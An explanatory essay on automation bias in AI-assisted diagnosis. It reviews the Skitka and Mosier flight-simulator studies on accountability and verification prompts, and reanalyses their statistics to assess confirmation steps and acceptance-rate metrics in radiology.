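# Automation bias, accountability and confirmation steps in AI-assisted diagnosis

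## What are automation bias and a confirmation step?

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, where computers had taken over navigation, fuel planning and much of the fault detection. It is now also a concern in medicine, where AI systems suggest diagnoses from scans and patient records, and clinicians decide whether the suggestions are right. Some systems include a confirmation step, which is an action the interface requires before the AI's suggestion becomes the clinician's decision.

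People who argue for confirmation steps often cite experiments from the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues. Students working with a computerised aid made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to be held accountable for their accuracy. A hospital that asks its doctors to click "confirm" hopes for a similar effect.

### Automation bias and its two errors

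In its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software for clinicians, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, defines automation bias as a propensity to "over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had earlier defined it in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, as using the machine's output as a rule of thumb instead of actively looking for and processing information.

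The term "over-rely" implies that someone knows how much reliance is right. The FAA's definition needs no such standard, and under it a person can show the bias and still get the answer right. For example, a radiologist who accepts ten AI suggestions in a row without looking at the images has used the machine's output in place of the evidence ten times, even if all ten suggestions are correct. The FAA acknowledges that rules of thumb usually serve people well. Problems arise when the machine is wrong, and they take two forms.

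An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several of these studies, describes a clear example. Undergraduates sat at a computer that simulated some of the tasks of flying an airliner. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events, but it failed to announce six out of a hundred. Both groups had the gauges and the map in plain view, yet students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

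A similar error could occur in diagnosis. Software that marks suspected nodules on a chest scan might miss one, and a radiologist who would have found it unaided might then check only the marked spots and report the rest of the lung as clear.

A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice when better evidence is available. In the same simulator, the aid sometimes gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not, so a student who followed such an instruction made a commission error.

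*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a diagnostic experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, after being shown a category they believed an AI had suggested. Very experienced readers, who could check the suggestion against the image, rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

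The words "although better evidence was available" narrow that definition. The FDA describes a commission error simply as following incorrect advice, which would include a doctor who checks everything there is to check, finds nothing against the AI's suggestion and follows it into a mistake. Skitka uses a narrower meaning, in which people follow the machine instead of verifying what it tells them, or despite information that contradicts it. The narrower meaning is better for judging a confirmation step, because such a step can't supply evidence that nobody has.

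### Veto and approval

Engineers often rank automated systems by how much they leave to the user. The FAA lists ten levels, drawing on work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the first level, the system offers no help. At the next three, it offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At the fifth, it carries out an action if the user approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top four levels, the system acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether and when it informs the user.

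Approval and veto are adjacent on this scale and differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Human-factors researchers call it management by consent when the machine waits for approval, and management by exception when it acts unless someone stops it. The US Army's Patriot missile system used management by exception during the Iraq war. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that its operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution. An operator who was still undecided after that had, in effect, agreed. The operators also lacked training, and their displays were confusing and often incorrect. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

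A confirmation step is a form of management by consent, so the AI's finding stays out of the record if the radiologist does nothing. This protects against errors when the radiologist is distracted or away from the desk, but much less when the radiologist is present and approves everything, because the step then adds only one hand movement.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA also advises designers to go no higher than the level of automation at which the system suggests a preferred option. Diagnosis is surely such a task, so on a strict reading, an AI that writes its finding into the report when the doctor clicks is one level too high. It seems fair to answer that a draft report harms nobody until someone acts on it, but a doctor who clicks still skips some of the work of writing up the finding.

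### Five designs under one name

The phrase "confirmation step" covers at least five designs, and they demand very different amounts of thought.

The simplest confirmation step is a single click to accept. A proposal from IHE, an initiative that writes standards for connecting hospital computer systems, describes a typical case. A radiologist reviews a scan and accepts or rejects the AI's findings, and the accepted ones go into the report. IHE's *Radiology (RAD) Domain*, the group's list of its imaging standards, includes a standard for recording these decisions called AI Result Assessment for Imaging, which IHE published for trial implementation in June 2025. Clicking only requires the user to notice the suggestion and choose a button. A careful radiologist will compare the finding with the image first, but the same words go into the report whether the radiologist clicks after a minute's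 study or after half a second.

A displayed reminder to verify is an explicit instruction to make that comparison. Skitka's group tried such a prompt in the simulator. To follow it, the user has to read the message, think of what evidence would count against the machine's output, and look at that evidence, but all of this is optional. Strictly speaking, the reminder is a confirmation step only when it requires an action, such as dismissing it or pressing an attached accept button.

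Other designs require the clinician to write a reason for accepting the AI's suggestion or for overriding it. This takes more effort than a click, but the reason need not be about the patient. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents judged mammograms on their own, reassessed them with AI output, and reported why they had changed anything. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked. In other cases they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and this was the dominant reason when they changed only their confidence and not the rating. Trusting the AI more is an honest reason, but it is also a fair description of automation bias.

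If clinicians must give a reason only when they override the AI, agreeing with it becomes the quickest way to finish the case.

In a commit-first workflow, the clinician records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so they have to do the whole diagnostic task themselves. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends teaching clinicians a similar strategy, an "independent first-pass assessment". Once the AI's answer appears, the clinician also has to compare the two diagnoses and decide which to believe. However, they can comply with the workflow without making this comparison, by simply switching to the AI's answer.

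Existing plans for radiology departments do not obviously provide for a commit-first workflow, in which the radiologist enters a reading before seeing the AI's result. In draft guidance, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists asks that the AI analysis be complete and available in the image archive before a human reporter starts interpreting the scan. Software could still hold the result back until the radiologist has entered a reading, but someone would have to build that feature. Researchers call features like this, and some versions of the written reason, cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make the user think before accepting advice.

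The remaining design, and the most familiar, is a signature on the finished report. Several of the FDA's examples involve software that drafts a summary or diagnosis for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. In principle, a signature demands a lot, because the signer vouches for every sentence, but it is also the least specific of the five designs. By the time of signing, the AI's findings may be mixed in with the radiologist's own. The report as a whole needs the signer's approval, but each AI finding stays in it unless the signer removes it.

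These designs also differ in which errors they can catch. Clicks, reminders and written reasons normally attach to a suggestion, but an omission error happens where there is no suggestion. If the AI misses a nodule, no accept button appears beside it. A clinician could catch the miss by reading the whole image first, or by going back to it before signing. Software could ask the clinician to confirm that a scan is clear, but that click would cover the entire scan and give very little information about any part of it. The FAA expected a similar difference with training, which it thought might reduce commission errors among new users but was less likely to reduce omission errors.

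### From accountability to a confirm button

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone and bear consequences for it. The reasoning that leads from the early experiments to a confirmation step in a hospital has three premises:

1. Accountability reduces automation bias.
2. A confirmation step creates accountability.
3. What held for operators in simulators holds for clinicians.

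Therefore, a confirmation step will reduce automation bias among clinicians.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold. One premise is that accountability reduces automation bias. Cummings summarises the main evidence for this, which is that subjects in flight-simulator trials made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to justify their strategies and outcomes. The effect may well depend on whether people expect to be judged on how they reached a decision (process accountability) or on how it turned out (outcome accountability). A doctor who mainly fears blame for a bad outcome may conclude that agreeing with the machine is easier to defend than overruling it, in which case accountability would make the bias worse.

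Whether a confirmation step creates accountability depends on institutions as much as on software. Cummings argued that accountability in complex systems will most likely come from organisational structure and the policies of higher management. Cummings also applied the simulator result to interface design, but did not propose a button. The only concrete design suggestion was to involve as few people as possible in each decision, so that nobody could leave the responsibility to the rest of the group.

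A click creates accountability only if the clinician expects that somebody will look at it and may ask about it. In the IHE proposal, the archive keeps the radiologist's verdicts for analysing the AI's performance, and the results go to the vendor or the regulator. This is a sensible way to monitor the AI, but it gives the radiologist no reason to expect questions.

Even a signature may not settle who is responsible. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview study, one doctor said that doctors sign the treatment orders, then asked how much of the blame for wrong AI advice falls on the developers. A confirmation step may also create accountability for the wrong thing. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, a report from a European radiology congress, describes attendees' concern that someone could use a radiologist's disagreement with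 the AI against them. Radiologists who share this concern have a reason to accept the AI's output even when they disagree with it.

It is hard to predict whether an effect found in the simulator study would be smaller or larger in a clinic. The participants were undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, and they knew that their gauges were always right, so they could see at a glance when the aid was wrong. A radiologist who doubts an AI finding has no such gauge. The image may be ambiguous, which makes checking harder, but the radiologist's years of training in reading images make it easier.

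A commit-first workflow, in which clinicians record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, might reduce automation bias even if the accountability argument for it is bad. Having to read the scan first might be enough, even if nobody ever looks at the recorded diagnosis. A trial showing that the workflow helps would therefore not show that accountability was the reason. The trial would also have to measure over-acceptance, the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians adopt, rather than the share of all suggestions they adopt.

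## What did Skitka and her colleagues find about accountability and reminders to verify?

Most of the early evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from one research group. In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues put students and professional pilots through simulated flights with an automated aid. They made some participants accountable for their performance and had some of the aid's messages include a reminder to check them. Students held accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors. Accountability did not detectably improve pilots' performance, and the reminder made no detectable difference to students.

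### The simulated flight

The student experiments used a program that NASA's Ames Research Center had developed to imitate an airline pilot's monitoring and steering work. Skitka's report to NASA describes it in detail. The joystick tracking task, in the top right quarter of the screen, ran continuously and took more of the students' attention than anything else.

The gauges were in the lower left, each with its own button. When three went into the red together, the student was supposed to press a separate reset button. If the student did nothing for ten seconds, the event counted as missed and the gauge returned to normal. The map was in the lower right, with points marked in red or blue. The student pressed a button of the matching colour at each point, as if radioing the aircraft's position to a control tower.

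The top left belonged to the automated aid. When an event occurred, the aid displayed a message about it and recommended a response.

Each student had two five-minute practice runs with feedback, then flew eight flights of just over eight minutes each. Together the flights contained 100 events: 56 with a single gauge, 22 with three gauges and 22 on the map. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It displayed nothing for six, and for the other six it made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted.

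Skitka and her colleagues counted an omission error only when a student did not respond to an event at all. Pressing the wrong button did not count as an omission, because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

The aid could not press buttons, so every commission error involved a student who read a recommendation and carried it out by hand. This is quite close to what a radiologist does when clicking to accept an AI finding. The simulator had something like a one-click confirmation step from the start, and students still made many errors.

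### What the aid gained and what it cost

In the first experiment, 80 students flew these flights, half with the aid and half without. The students with the aid missed more of the six unannounced events than those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The NASA report misstates the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events. Skitka gives it as 65%, but the students missed an average of 2.44 out of six events, which makes it 59%. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the journal version published in November 1999, students erred on 41% of the events when the aid was silent and on 65% when it gave a false prompt. So 65% is the share of wrong recommendations that students followed, and it seems to have been reported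 as an accuracy rate by mistake.

The averages in the NASA report are also consistent if one uses 59%. The table breaks down the number of events students got right. The third-row entry for unaided students is their total minus the other two groups of events.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with the aid | Correct, without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right response | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
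| Displayed nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Recommended a wrong response | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped overall. Students who had it got about 11 more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, for a net gain of about five. A hospital that removed every AI suggestion would eliminate automation bias, but it would also lose any benefit from the suggestions.

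The aid would have stopped improving students' responses overall if it had failed on roughly one event in five. Each correct recommendation raised a student's chance of a right response by about 13 percentage points, and each failure lowered it by about 52, so the gains and losses would cancel out at that failure rate. This estimate assumes that students would have trusted a worse aid just as much, which they might not have.

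Skitka observes that aided students performed at almost exactly the level of the aid, which was right 88 times in 100. This match is a coincidence, because the students did not simply follow the aid. They caught nearly half of its failures and mishandled about five of the events it got right. A student who always followed it would have made all twelve possible errors.

The students also underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. The experimenters had told them that their other instruments were perfectly accurate, yet they still followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations. Telling users that an AI is fallible may therefore do little to prevent automation bias, since these students already believed that their aid was fallible.

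Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. The correlations were fairly strong, at 0.44 for one type of error and 0.66 for the other, but they come from only 39 students, who answered a questionnaire after making the errors. Someone who has handed over responsibility might take it back if they expected to be held accountable for the result.

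### Students who had to answer for their accuracy

In its main accountability experiment, published in 2000, the group again tested students in a flight simulator. Students made accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable.

This experimental result supports the first premise for the students and the task studied. It applies to confirmation steps only if those steps resemble what the students faced.

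Both of the successful versions of accountability covered the decisions that the aid could get wrong. A student who expected questions only about the joystick task would have no reason to look at the gauges more often, and might well look less. Hospitals can make the same mistake by auditing whether every AI finding has a recorded response. That audit gives doctors a good reason to record responses, but no reason to study the scan.

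If Cummings's summary of the simulator trials is right, the students also expected to justify both how they had worked and their results. The experiment therefore combined process accountability with outcome accountability, so it can't show which of them reduced the errors.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on people working with automation, quotes the 2000 paper's description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. This describes accountability by its effect on thinking. If something counts as accountability only when it makes people take in more information, we should expect it to reduce a bias that consists in taking in too little. That leaves open which arrangements produce the pressure, and a button doesn't necessarily produce it just because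 it is called an accountability measure.

In the earlier research that Wilkins reviewed, the pressure came partly from the researcher, who was present during the experiment as an authority figure. People tend to comply with authority figures who are in the room, but a radiologist reading scans at night usually works without one. Wilkins also points out that most of the experiments seem to have been short, so nobody knew how long the effect lasts.

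Wilkins tested whether accountability works without the authority figure. Forty people played a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: the number of resources they shared, their own score and their partner's score. They did not differ significantly when asked how prepared they were to justify their decisions, which was the measure of accountability itself.

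Either people's behaviour changed without their feeling more accountable, or the question measured that feeling poorly. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive, which seems right, especially as the three measures all come from the same game and are probably correlated. The partner also didn't give advice that a player could wrongly accept, so we can learn little about automation bias itself from the study.

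Wilkins also used a much starker contrast than any found in a hospital. Doctors always know that records are kept. They sign their reports, and colleagues or courts may read them years later. A confirmation step may add slightly to the considerable accountability they already have, but we can't infer the effect of that small addition from an experiment that compared an interview against no record-keeping at all.

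Wilkins found only one other study of accountability in people using automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task. Some had an aid that was right 80% of the time, and others had one that was right 60% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable. The result fits well with the 2000 experiment, but the study is small for this purpose, with about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability.

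Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which people used an AI tool to help them choose job candidates. Emphasising that the final hiring decision was theirs didn't help, but showing them ratings on several separate factors instead of a single overall score did.

One could object that the hiring study did not test accountability. Wilkins distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which is an obligation that someone has whether or not anyone will ever ask them to explain themselves. The people in the hiring study learned that the decision was theirs, but they were not warned that someone would question them about it. I think this is a fair defense of accountability, but it does not support using a confirm button. The usual wording on such a button, which says roughly that the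 clinician has reviewed the finding and takes responsibility for it, is much closer to the hiring study than to an interview.

### Pilots who felt accountable

In 1998, two years before the student experiment appeared, the group published a study of professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated flights in a highly automated cockpit, with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance compared with the rest.

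The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they reported feeling. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had reported a similar result from two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. People who perceived themselves as accountable were significantly less likely to show automation bias in a simulated cockpit. Comparing people who do and don't perceive themselves as accountable does not justify the causal phrase "ameliorating effects" in the title.

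Although the researchers chose which pilots to make accountable, they could not control which ones felt accountable. More conscientious pilots are likely both to check the instruments and to report feeling accountable for their flying, so the two would go together even if the feeling had no influence on the checking.

The pilots' behavior could also have influenced how accountable they said they felt. If they described their feelings after the flight, those who had just spent it comparing instruments would have had better grounds for saying that they took responsibility for how they used the automation than those who had simply relied on the computer.

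The analysis was also post hoc, meaning that the researchers did it after seeing that the planned comparison had failed. There are usually many ways to divide up a group of participants, and some will produce a significant difference by luck. The pattern is plausible and worth testing in a new experiment, but it doesn't change the result of the planned comparison.

If feeling accountable really does make pilots check more, though, the failure of the planned comparison suggests that the researchers did not make pilots feel much more accountable. This would not be surprising, since professional pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and an experimenter can add little to that. A hospital has the same problem. It can introduce rules, reviews and confirmation buttons, but it cannot directly make clinicians feel accountable. If these measures don't produce that feeling, the hospital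 won't get the extra checking that the feeling might bring.

Making pilots accountable may still have a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect. But the pilots were trained professionals doing a version of their own job, which makes them the closest match to clinicians in this early research, and the planned test of accountability found no significant effect for them. Neither of the two studies that Wilkins found is the pilot study, so a reader who relied on that review would get a rosier picture than the evidence supports.

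### The word "Verify"

The closest early test of a confirmation step was a separate experiment with 144 students, who flew in 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every recommendation from the aid, and the other half saw the same recommendations without it.

The researchers also varied the training. They told some crews that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and the map, and told others that they must. They gave the remaining crews the same instruction to check, and explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, that this leads to omission and commission errors, and that watching the instruments even when the aid is silent can prevent these errors.

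In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while doing a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, meant to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

Commission errors remained common, averaging 3.25 out of six. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member had a detectable effect on them. Only the training made a significant difference. Crews told about the two kinds of error averaged 2.59, compared with 3.31 for crews told only that they must verify and 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training. Nothing the researchers tried significantly affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment as *Automation bias and errors*, with the same main findings.

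It is tempting to conclude that reminders don't work. But how large a benefit could this experiment have detected? The number of commission errors varied a lot between crews, with a standard deviation of 1.88. With 48 crews in each half of the comparison, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

1.88 × √(2/48) ≈ 0.38 errors.

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here that difference is 1.07 errors out of six opportunities. Crews made 3.25 errors on average, so the reminder would have had to prevent about a third of them to have an 80% chance of being detected. If it had prevented a quarter of them, an experiment of this size would still have missed the benefit more than four times in ten.

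A hospital might be very glad to prevent a quarter of its commission errors by adding one word to a screen. The fair conclusion is that the reminder did not have a large effect, but it may have had a small one or none.

The evidence for the training also calls for caution. Skitka reports an F statistic of 12.80 for it. This statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value that high would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the averages and standard deviations in the same report give only about 3.8, if the crews were evenly divided between the three kinds of training. The variation between groups is 12.6 before any division, which is close to the reported figure, so perhaps somebody copied down the wrong number.

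A value of 3.8 still passes the usual threshold, which is about 3.1 here, so it is reasonable to believe that explaining the errors worked better than ordinary training. The difference was 1.25 errors, give or take about 0.9. The evidence that explaining the errors worked better than only telling crews they must verify is much weaker. That difference was 0.72 errors, also give or take about 0.9, so it could easily be zero. Skitka reports that the explanation worked better than both alternatives, but the published averages and spreads support only the comparison with ordinary training.

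For the same reason, the results don't show that the bare instruction to verify had no effect. Crews that received it made about half an error fewer than crews with ordinary training. The difference may well be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of that size.

The word "Verify" may have had little effect because it appeared with every recommendation, right or wrong, so students couldn't use it to tell which ones to doubt. Most of the time, a student who obeyed it would have checked the gauges, found that the aid was right, and let the joystick target drift in the meantime. After a few rounds of this, many people would stop reading the word. It also appeared only with recommendations, so students got no reminder when the aid missed an event.

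Students also had to press a button to carry out each recommendation, so the design resembled an accept button with a line of text asking the radiologist to check the image first. Anyone who proposes that design based on this research is relying on work in which something very similar produced no detectable benefit.

Adding a second crew member did not help, perhaps because it gave each student one more partner to rely on. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people slack off when they share a task with a computer, much as they do in a group, and Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The co-pilot was there to help the pilot, and the set-up did not require either of them to explain a decision to the other.

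### Failing to look, or looking and siding with the aid

A reminder to verify can only help someone who hasn't looked at the evidence. It would be pointless for a student who had read the gauge, seen that it contradicted the aid, and sided with the aid anyway. So it would help to know whether the students who made commission errors had read the gauge.

Skitka's group tried to find out by giving people the gauge readings, so they didn't have to look for them. Seventy students read a story in which they were flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a loud bang, the aircraft became hard to handle, and they smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Turning off the wrong engine could leave them unable to reach an airport.

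Each student then made 18 choices between the two engines. For each choice, the researchers stated how often the computer was right (50%, 80% or 90%), how often the gauges were right (the same three figures), and whether the nearest airport was close or far. They scored a choice as +1 if the student sided with the computer and −1 if with the gauges, so a group with no preference would average zero.

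The actual average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed the more reliable one, regardless of how far away the airport was. Skitka concluded that people do not discount evidence just because it comes from a gauge, and that students made commission errors in the simulator because they did not check other sources before acting.

However, individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign that some students systematically preferred gauges and others preferred computers. Students could also get exactly these scores by always following the more reliable source and breaking ties the same way each time. One source was more reliable in 12 of the 18 choices, and a student who always followed it would side with the computer six times and with the gauges six times. The two sources were equally reliable in the other six choices,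 so a student who always chose the computer in those would score 6/18, or 0.33, and one who always chose the gauges would score −0.33.

So the students may have had preferences that mattered only when the stated percentages gave them no guidance. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to diagnosis. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow is not told how reliable the AI is on that scan, or how reliable their own eyes are. Cases without clear guidance may be common in a clinic, and those are the cases where a habit of siding with the computer could affect the diagnosis.

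The story is also weaker evidence about the simulator than Skitka suggests. Students weighed both sources sensibly when they were given both, told how reliable each was, and allowed to think, but this does not show where they were looking when they made errors in the simulator, with a joystick in one hand and ten seconds to respond. They may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and failed to take in the readings. Later experiments on automated aids found evidence of both, and of people who noticed contradictory information and discounted it. The group's own 2000 paper on accountability also attributed commission errors partly to a belief in the aid's superior judgement and partly to a failure to use other information.

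A further complication is that people may prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the simulator, the aid usually recommended pressing a button, while the gauges often implied that no action was needed. A student who followed the aid might have been responding more to the recommendation to act than to its source. The group examined this with two more stories.

In one of them, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. Either the car's computer warned of engine trouble while the gauges looked normal, or the reverse. On average, students sided with whichever source implied that they should stop. They did this mainly in a safe neighbourhood, where stopping carried little risk, and showed no clear preference in a dangerous one. In the other story, 61 students supervised a nuclear reactor, and again tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the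 computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The tendency was stronger when ignoring a real fault could have released radiation.

This is arguably sensible behaviour. If stopping the car is a minor inconvenience and driving on could ruin the engine, one should stop even for a fairly unreliable warning. Skitka treats it as a bias because people acted on the less reliable source, but the harm each mistake would do also matters. Similarly, a radiologist might accept a doubtful AI finding because an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed cancer. If the finding turned out to be nothing, that would count as accepting wrong advice, though it might have nothing to do with trusting the machine.

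What people say about their own checking is not a reliable guide to what they do. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire during a simulated flight. While preparing, they had been reminded of five other signs of a fire to look for. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

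These pilots knew the right procedure and could state it. In the 1998 study, pilots explaining how they reached their decisions were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. A confirmation step that asks clinicians whether they have checked the image, or why they agree with the AI, relies on the same kind of self-report. A doctor could honestly report seeing the signs that ought to accompany the diagnosis and be mistaken.

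## If a confirmation step raises acceptance, has it done harm?

Since clinicians' own accounts of their checking are unreliable, a hospital that adds a confirmation step will probably measure what they do instead. The easiest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of all AI suggestions that clinicians adopt. A rise could mean that clinicians are accepting suggestions without checking them, or that they have stopped ignoring good advice. Which it is depends on whether the extra suggestions they accepted were correct, and the acceptance rate doesn't measure that.

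Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, report that a confirmation step "raises acceptance by 23%" in mental health diagnosis. The figure comes from 480,000 simulations with "synthetic psychologists", and no clinician took part. For each one, the program chooses at random, with preset weights, whether to confirm the AI's severity rating or move it up or down. If it chooses an override whose probability is below a threshold, it changes the choice to a confirmation. This rule can only raise acceptance, so the result is at least partly built in. Even if the result had come from real psychologists, we wouldn't know whether the extra ratings they accepted were right.

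### Three rates

Two other rates are needed:

over-acceptance = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

under-acceptance = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

The acceptance rate mixes the two. If a share p of the AI's suggestions is right, then

acceptance rate = p × (1 − under-acceptance) + (1 − p) × over-acceptance.

With an accurate AI, p is close to 1 and over-acceptance hardly affects the total acceptance rate. If the AI is right 90% of the time and clinicians go from rejecting all of its errors to accepting all of them, the acceptance rate rises by only ten percentage points. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the rate rises by two points, which a hospital could easily attribute to a different mix of patients.

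Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the same acceptance rate can lead to very different numbers of correct decisions when each decision has two possible answers. In their example, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person accepts seven of its ten suggestions. If the person accepts the seven right ones, all ten decisions are correct. If the person accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are correct. By the same reasoning, a person who accepts 88% of the suggestions from an AI that is right 90% of the time could be accepting none of the wrong suggestions, all of them, or any share in between.

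The acceptance rate is a good measure when the AI is never wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people only appropriate financial advice, so every rejection was a mistake. People who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on, which we can safely call under-acceptance. Diagnostic AI can be wrong, so a radiologist who rejects its advice isn't necessarily making a mistake.

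### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI makes a suggestion in each of 1,000 cases, and 100 of the suggestions are wrong. Without a confirmation step, clinicians accept 85% of the right suggestions and 40% of the wrong ones. With confirmation step A, they accept 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. With step B, they accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. These figures are hypothetical.

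| | Right suggestions accepted (of 900) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 100) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 765 | 40 | 80.5% | 825 |
| Step A | 855 | 30 | 88.5% | 925 |
| Step B | 810 | 70 | 88.0% | 840 |
| Accepting everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 900 |

The last column assumes that a clinician who rejects a wrong suggestion always goes on to make the right diagnosis.

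A hospital that tracked only acceptance would see almost the same rise under both steps. But over-acceptance falls from 40% to 30% under A and rises to 70% under B. B has failed badly if the hospital introduced the step to reduce automation bias.

Yet clinicians make 15 more correct decisions under B than at the start, because they accept 45 more right suggestions and only 30 more wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula for people who can't tell right advice from wrong and accept suggestions at random. With this AI, such people would make 744 correct decisions at the starting acceptance rate and 804 at B's, because most of what they accept is right. The clinicians in the example beat random acceptance by 81 decisions at the start, 117 under A and only 36 under B. So B gains 60 correct decisions by making clinicians accept more, and loses 45 by making them worse at choosing what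 to accept.

As the table's last row shows, clinicians who accepted everything without looking would make 900 correct decisions, more than at the start or under B. Anyone who judges a confirmation step by overall accuracy alone would therefore have to prefer clinicians who don't look at all to either of those situations.

One reason to resist that conclusion is that some errors do more harm than others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should measure reliance by what is gained or lost, instead of treating all errors alike. Compared with no step, B adds 30 accepted errors and removes 45 rejections of correct advice. It is therefore worse than no step only if accepting an error does more than 1.5 times (45/30) as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

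Whether B does harm depends on what the AI is suggesting. If the AI marks possible lung nodules, accepting a wrong mark leads to an unnecessary scan, while rejecting a right one may mean a missed cancer. The ratio is then well below 1.5, and B is an improvement. If the AI instead picks out scans that are clear, accepting a wrong all-clear may mean a missed cancer, while rejecting a right one usually means some extra reading or a follow-up scan. B could then do serious harm. Clinicians have behaved the same way in both cases, so a hospital that pools the two kinds of suggestion could miss the harm.

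The threshold of 1.5 also depends on how accurate the AI and the clinicians are. If the AI erred in 2% of cases and clinicians accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice as before, the threshold would rise to about 8. It also rises if clinicians often reject a wrong suggestion but then make a different mistake. If only half of those rejections led to the right diagnosis, the 30 extra accepted errors would mean only 15 fewer correct decisions, and the threshold would double to 3.

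B is still not a remedy for automation bias. When it helps, it works by making clinicians defer to the AI more, and a hospital that wants more deference could simply tell clinicians how accurate the AI is.

### What the clinician would have decided alone

Over-acceptance is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it includes cases where wrong advice didn't change the diagnosis. For example, a radiologist might accept an AI's wrong report of a normal scan when they would have overlooked the fracture anyway.

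To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses dengue screening as an illustration, makes the same exclusion, on the ground that reliance is impossible to infer when the two already agree. From the remaining cases, Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses:

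relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

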